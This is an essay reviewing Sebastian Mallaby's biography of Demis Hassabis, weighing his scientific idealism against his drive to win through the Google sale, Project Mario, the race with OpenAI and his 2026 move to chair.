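DeepMind later predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and released them in a free public database. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. But AlphaFold 2 gives only a still picture of a molecule that moves and reacts with others. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs, and Hassabis hopes to build on this to simulate a whole cell, a goal he has had for more than twenty years. The cell would probably be yeast, and biologists could try out experiments on the simulation before doing them in the laboratory.

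The questions that first drew Hassabis to science, such as what time is, have no large set of known answers for training a machine and no score for measuring its progress. To answer them, he needs a machine with the general abilities of a scientist, and building one is the first step of his plan.

### The cost of preferring science to engineering

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI as a place where engineers used brute force and had no real ideas about intelligence. OpenAI was training larger and larger transformers on internet text. It released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, and neither impressed Hassabis.

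DeepMind's business plan had listed the hypothesis that "language is intelligence expressed" among its rivals' mistakes. In *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis picks up a glass in the pub and asks whether a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would know that the glass would smash if he dropped it, or how heavy it would feel. He thought it probably wouldn't, because words are only symbols and a machine has to act in the world, or in a simulation, to connect them with anything. He also thought human behaviour was far too varied for the internet to cover. He would have guessed that describing it took about 10⁵⁰ bits of information, while the internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words.

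Hassabis changed his mind in 2020 because GPT-3's answers no longer looked like regurgitation, Mallaby told UX Magazine. Hassabis now says that language contains more information about the world than he had thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience. He also concludes that human life is less varied than he had supposed. His figures are only guesses, and a model can write convincingly about most human situations without having captured them all. But his own theory of nature should have made him more hopeful, because language is a product of human evolution and history that has survived for a very long time, and by his reasoning a neural network ought to be able to learn its structure.

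McCluskey concludes that DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws in about 2019. These laws describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. He grants that OpenAI would have failed with brute force alone, but he thinks people in AI have more often underestimated brute force than intelligence. Hassabis's own account supports him. He told the Stanford audience that the power of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years, but a very expensive one.

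A mistaken theory can't explain the whole delay, though. Hassabis had changed his mind by 2020, and ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022. The theory also doesn't explain why Google was behind again in the summer of 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by then. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected AI coding. One said it had been too busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, which sounds like a commercial misjudgement rather than scientific snobbery.

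Hassabis still hopes that science will matter more than scale. He told Manyika that he would not be surprised if AGI needed a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. Mallaby thinks this is partly wishful thinking. He told UX Magazine that Hassabis tends to predict a later date for AGI than some of his rivals do because he can't stand the idea that there might be no great discoveries left on the way.

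### The general relativity test

In the Stanford interview, published in June 2026, Hassabis said he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. He said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", by which he meant the start of a new human era. He now includes productivity and much else in the second step of his plan, but says he has tried to do his own work in science and medicine.

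Hassabis also judges AGI as a scientist would. He told Manyika that existing systems could solve hard problems but could not come up with a deep conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, and that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (In October 2026 the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported a version with a 1911 cutoff.) He would want several achievements of this order, and then exhaustive checks for weaknesses, before accepting that a machine had general intelligence.

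It is a good test because the machine couldn't look up the answer, but the result would be hard to interpret. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the machine would start with two of his best clues. But it would have far less text to learn from than a modern model has, which might explain a failure.

Rival laboratories have since made great progress in the other half of mathematics, solving problems that people have posed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Ball (2026) recounts in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, a month after OpenAI had proved a weaker form. The proof shows how capable the language models that Hassabis once doubted can be, but Riemann posed the problem in 1859, so it remains open whether a machine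 could have posed it.

### Should he be building something else?

The reviewer for The Critic thinks the quest wastes Hassabis's gifts. In the reviewer's view, DeepMind has produced "eye-catching showcase demonstrations", AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, and even if AGI were possible, no government would trust it to set interest rates or write a peace treaty. The reviewer wonders what "lasting, tangible marvels" Hassabis might have created instead.

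The remark about AlphaFold misses the point, since its job is to predict the shapes of proteins that biologists already know about. The question about marvels is better, and Hassabis partly agrees with it. "There should be 20 AlphaFolds," he said at Stanford, and the industry had to "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer". He answers the charge of waste by saying that the two projects help each other. He would have liked to develop AGI slowly, using parts of the research along the way to make specialised systems that cure diseases. He cites AlphaFold, which uses many of the ideas behind general systems but does only one job.

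This is a strong defence of DeepMind's research up to 2020 but a weaker one of AGI, because if specialised systems can cure diseases, people could have the cures without a general machine. Hassabis would presumably answer that specialised systems can't explain the nature of time. In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He said he would also put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company he leads, which is trying to use AlphaFold's methods to develop drugs. He told his staff it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world".

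## Does idealism or the drive to win prevail in Mallaby's account?

Before their first dinner, Hassabis told Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about Ender, a small, brilliant boy whom the military trains to fight an alien species. In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby recalls wondering whether Hassabis really saw himself as the saviour of humanity, and why he would admit it to a writer. Hassabis, unembarrassed, said he identified with Ender because you have to give everything to your mission.

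The comparison to Ender is less flattering than it looks. Ender wins only because his commanders tell him that the last battles are exercises, and he is horrified to learn that he has wiped out a species. He is rather like Robert Oppenheimer, the other figure who hangs over Mallaby's book. Hassabis brought up the atom bomb himself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Modern Oppenheimer + Mailbag Contest Winners*, Mallaby says he asked what DeepMind's first office was like, and Hassabis replied that just outside was the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hassabis found this perfect because DeepMind was doing the modern version of the Manhattan Project.

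Hassabis combined the two images in his version of the singleton scenario. He imagined a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this a mash-up of Ender's space station and the bomb-makers' camp in New Mexico. As long as nobody else was building AGI, the plan satisfied both Hassabis's idealism and his drive to win, since he could build it carefully and still be first.

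Curiosity may be another motive. According to The Wire, Hinton said at the Royal Society in London that discovery is "too sweet" to resist, and Mallaby says in Brunswick's *Can a Great Person Be Good?* that this sweetness is why Hassabis pursues AI. A curious scientist might carry on even if the work were dangerous and someone else were ahead.

### The sale to Google

By late 2012 Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to back any further. Google was interested, partly because co-founder Larry Page's father had worked on early AI. To make Google move faster, Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said that AI would be central to Facebook. Hassabis then mentioned augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. As Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg thought everything was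 amazing. Hassabis turned Facebook down, although it had offered more than Google. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power.

A regulatory filing from 2014 gives Hassabis's stake as 21 per cent, so taking Google's lower offer cost him a lot of money. His choice supports a New Statesman reviewer's judgement that he seems uninterested in money or power except as means to his project. But it does not settle whether idealism or the drive to win was stronger. Google accepted two conditions that an idealist would want: a ban on military uses and an ethics committee separate from its corporate leadership. It also had the computers that anyone hoping to win would need, and McCluskey, the LessWrong reviewer, thinks these mattered most.

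In return Hassabis gave up control. Mallaby defends the bargain by pointing out that Google later put nearly a billion dollars a year into research in London. McCluskey answers that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. But neither existed in 2014, and both have since relied heavily on money and computers from technology giants. The sale looks like a reasonable decision, but it depended on Google keeping its word, and Mallaby says in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Google "kind of reneged".

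### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and they listened to DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

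Idealism explains Hassabis's behaviour here better than competitiveness does. A man who cared only about winning would not have shown his plans to Musk, whose bid he had rejected the year before. Musk comes across worse. By Mallaby's account, he was still bitter about the bid and called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once made a game called *Evil Genius*. But Musk also had a serious worry. In a 2016 email that has since come out in court, he told OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world". This is an unfriendly but not absurd description of the singleton scenario. The scenario works only if everyone else trusts the group that goes first, and the people most worried about AI tended to trust themselves. Mallaby told Mounk, the political scientist and podcaster, that he was stunned by how many of the early laboratories began with concerns about safety.

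Hassabis had another chance to cooperate in about 2019. Four people who knew of the episode told reporters in 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had proposed a pact over dinner in Silicon Valley. Under the pact, if either laboratory got close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would work together. Hassabis declined. He had had good reason to distrust OpenAI since 2015, but the pact was probably the closest he could still get to a single careful group. He seems to have wanted such a group only if he ran it.

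### Project Mario

When Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit later did. People familiar with his effort have told reporters that Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, objected. They thought AI was too important to let go, and DeepMind's only customer was Google.

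Mallaby dates Project Mario, the code name for Hassabis's campaign for independent oversight, to 2016–2019. DeepMind proposed what Mallaby calls the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have won a vote without persuading at least two of the outsiders. This is good evidence that Hassabis was sincere, because the board would have restrained him as well as Google. But Google already had the final say over DeepMind, so three votes out of nine would have been a gain for him.

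When the talks stalled, Hassabis and his colleagues planned to raise $5 billion and leave. Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Hassabis was evidently willing to take Hoffman's money even though he believed Hoffman had helped to double-cross him, which suggests how badly he wanted to get out. In 2017 he and DeepMind's other leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away. The negotiations got as far as a $15 billion term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, and then collapsed. By 2019 the effort was fading, and DeepMind had neither independence nor an outside board.

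At the rate Google was then spending on DeepMind, $5 billion would have lasted about five years. Mallaby told the Council that leaked documents suggest OpenAI needs $660 billion between now and 2030 before it breaks even. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to find another rich backer, as OpenAI did with Microsoft.

Hassabis fought hard and in secret for Project Mario. Mallaby learned of it from other people, and DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he could not publish it. Hassabis stayed at Google without the safeguards he had asked for. Afterwards, he told Mallaby that being a good member of the team gave him a seat at the table, where he could speak up for safety when it mattered. Mallaby calls this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world".

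Suleyman had been the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. In 2019, after staff accused him of bullying, DeepMind took away most of his management duties, and he moved to Google at the end of the year. He has since apologised and said he drove people too hard. Hassabis could hardly have ignored the complaints, and nothing in Mallaby's account shows that he used them to get rid of an ally who had become inconvenient. Still, Hassabis lost the colleague most likely to keep pressing for the board at about the time he gave up on it himself.

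### The hedge fund and the Nobel Prize

During these years DeepMind also tried to use AI to trade on financial markets. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), an interview summary, describes this as a secret hedge fund meant to beat Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded Renaissance Technologies. In Mallaby's account, the project ended because Google was wary of it.

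People who knew the project gave reporters a different account in November 2025, saying it grew out of talks with the asset manager BlackRock that began in December 2015. Hassabis told BlackRock's team that DeepMind was an "Apollo programme" to solve intelligence and then everything else. One person familiar with the meeting said the later talk of markets sounded "grubby" by comparison. DeepMind continued alone, with more than twenty researchers and engineers. Its system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis did not make the project a priority, and work on it gradually stopped.

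Both accounts could be partly true, since Google's wariness would have given Hassabis a good reason to drop something that no longer interested him. But Mallaby portrays a man who wants to beat the best trader in the world until Google stops him, while Hassabis's colleagues describe someone with more important work to do. The colleagues' version better fits his other choices, such as keeping AlphaFold going when its team leader wanted to stop.

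Hassabis was competitive about science too. Three people said he told staff to look for problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize, and that the prize was one of DeepMind's business objectives. Google's spokesperson replied that a Nobel had "never been an end in itself". Even if the three are right, pursuing the prize did no harm in this case, because AlphaFold won it by being useful to biologists.

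### War with OpenAI

Hassabis reacted to ChatGPT by saying "this is war" and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on his lawn. Mallaby told the Council that he heard this right after the chatbot's release, but his book dates the remark about tanks to five months later. If the book is right, Hassabis still thought of it as a war after he'd had time to calm down.

Google had working chatbots in 2022 but held them back because they made things up and it feared this would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of such mistakes than Google had assumed. OpenAI was less careful and, according to Mallaby's book, hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

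After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Hassabis organised the work around what DeepMind called a strike team, an idea he had brought from the games industry. Researchers are free to follow their own ideas until the leaders choose a goal. Then they all drop their own projects and work on one shared codebase until they reach it. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way. Mallaby reckons that the merged laboratory overtook OpenAI within two and a half years.

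The drive to win explains most of this. But in 2023, while he was trying to catch up, Hassabis suggested that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hold an international conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak held it at Bletchley Park that November. Hassabis never mentioned his part in it to Mallaby, who heard about it from Sunak's advisers. Mallaby takes this silence as a sign that Hassabis means what he says about safety. It is a fairly good sign, because a man looking for credit would have told his biographer.

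The proposal was also a kind of idealism that would not have made him lose the race. Mallaby told Brunswick that Hassabis would be happy for governments to restrain every laboratory, but does not want to restrain himself while his competitors get ahead. In 2023 he was behind, so a general slowdown would have suited him, but that does not make the proposal insincere. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he was still warning that AI gets harder to keep safe as it becomes more of a race, even after his own position had improved.

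Because of the war, Hassabis lost more of the conditions he had set in 2014. Mallaby accepts that he has compromised on military uses. A 2026 forum post, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says that Google has since agreed to let the American Department of War use its models for essentially anything, including autonomous weapons. It also recounts how Alex Turner tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned. According to the post, Hassabis is still asking for regulation, including a standards body for the most advanced AI that would be inside the American government and similar to FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers.

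Google also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Mallaby told Executive Functions that these are dangerous by Hassabis's own analysis, because nobody can control them once they are released, and that one could call the contradiction hypocrisy. Mallaby defends Hassabis mainly by arguing that the race would continue if he resigned. This is probably true and excuses him for staying, but it does not explain why his laboratory has to release models that he thinks are unsafe.

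### From chief executive to chair

When an interviewer asked in March 2026 whether Hassabis could become chief executive of Google, Mallaby was unsure. Hassabis had told him that he sometimes dreamed of doing pure research at somewhere like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Einstein and Oppenheimer worked. But he also plainly enjoyed competing, and Mallaby suspected that Hassabis did not know which desire would prevail.

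In August Hassabis took a step towards Princeton by giving up his role as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and did not get the chief executive title.

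Hassabis said he was stepping back from daily operations because AGI is close and the next steps are critical for humanity. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he said this would let him concentrate on how AGI develops more broadly. eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) describes his new job as more focused on "long-term strategy".

Nolan's report suggests a less flattering explanation. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and Hassabis's fellow laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, Google also said that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent. A board unhappy with all this might well have wanted someone else in charge of products, but no one involved has said so. Hassabis had for years wanted more time for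 science, so the move may have suited both sides.

Hassabis's move to chair weakens the argument he had used to justify staying. By the end of Mallaby's book, the case for trusting him is that he is a good person in control. As chair he can still advise and object, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai.

### Einstein or Ender?

In McCluskey's view, Hassabis should have chosen between Einstein and Ender. Einstein did physics alongside a job at the patent office, and Hassabis has had some success at combining science with other work, but Ender's role leaves no time for anything else. McCluskey doubts that Hassabis is focused enough to be the person who decides how AI changes the world, and complains that Mallaby never says whether the two ambitions are compatible.

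Mallaby has been clearer about the tension in interviews. He told The Progress Network that half of Hassabis is a scientist who would love to be a professor, and the other half is a "super competitive capitalist operator". Hassabis, however, has told Mallaby several times that Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI, because building the next model is now the scientific progress. This view was convenient for him, since he had to build the next model anyway. In August he handed that work to someone else, and McCluskey seems to be right that one person could not do both jobs well.

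Even a more single-minded Hassabis might not have been able to be Ender, because the novel has one fleet and one commander, while Hassabis has several rivals. Mallaby argues that the world is no safer if two laboratories are careful and the others are not. With more focus, Hassabis might have released a chatbot before OpenAI did, but that would have put him ahead in the race without preventing it.

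Hassabis appears to know this. TBPN Digest reports, in its own words, that he told Mallaby he is succeeding as an AI inventor and failing as an AI steward. Mallaby gave a fuller paraphrase to Executive Functions, in which Hassabis calls his situation paradoxical. He found it amazingly gratifying that he and Legg had predicted very powerful AI by about 2030 and had been central to building it, but he had also hoped to control the technology and make it safe, "and that hasn't worked". Mallaby calls this the Oppenheimer syndrome, because Oppenheimer thought he could influence what President Truman did with the bomb, and Truman threw him out of his office.

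Mallaby sees Hassabis as a good person trapped in a race, much as Alan Greenspan understood financial bubbles better than his critics and still could not prevent the crash of 2008. The episodes in his book support a harsher reading, in which the drive to win prevails. Hassabis gave up money for his ideals and spent years fighting his employer over them. But whenever he had to choose between a safeguard and his place at the front of the race, he kept his place. He never tested his belief that leaving would achieve nothing, though he may have been right.

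McCluskey also doubts that the race was inevitable, a view Mallaby leans towards. He objects to the book's claim that competition with China made it almost impossible to stop the race among American laboratories. He points out that hostile countries have signed nuclear treaties, and that Musk and Altman started their race for reasons unrelated to China.

On China, Mallaby mostly agrees with him. He often points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came only six years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He would offer China more semiconductors if it stopped releasing open-weight models. He also rejects the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything, because it would still need to build data centres and power stations and fit the technology into one law firm after another. He considers the race inescapable for someone running a laboratory, but governments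 could still do something about it.

McCluskey has a good case about how the race began. Musk's grudge helped to create OpenAI, and a false rumour hastened ChatGPT's release. Without the grudge and the rumour, the race might have started later and gone more slowly. But it is hard to believe there would have been no race, because Google's researchers had published the transformer for anyone with enough computers to use.
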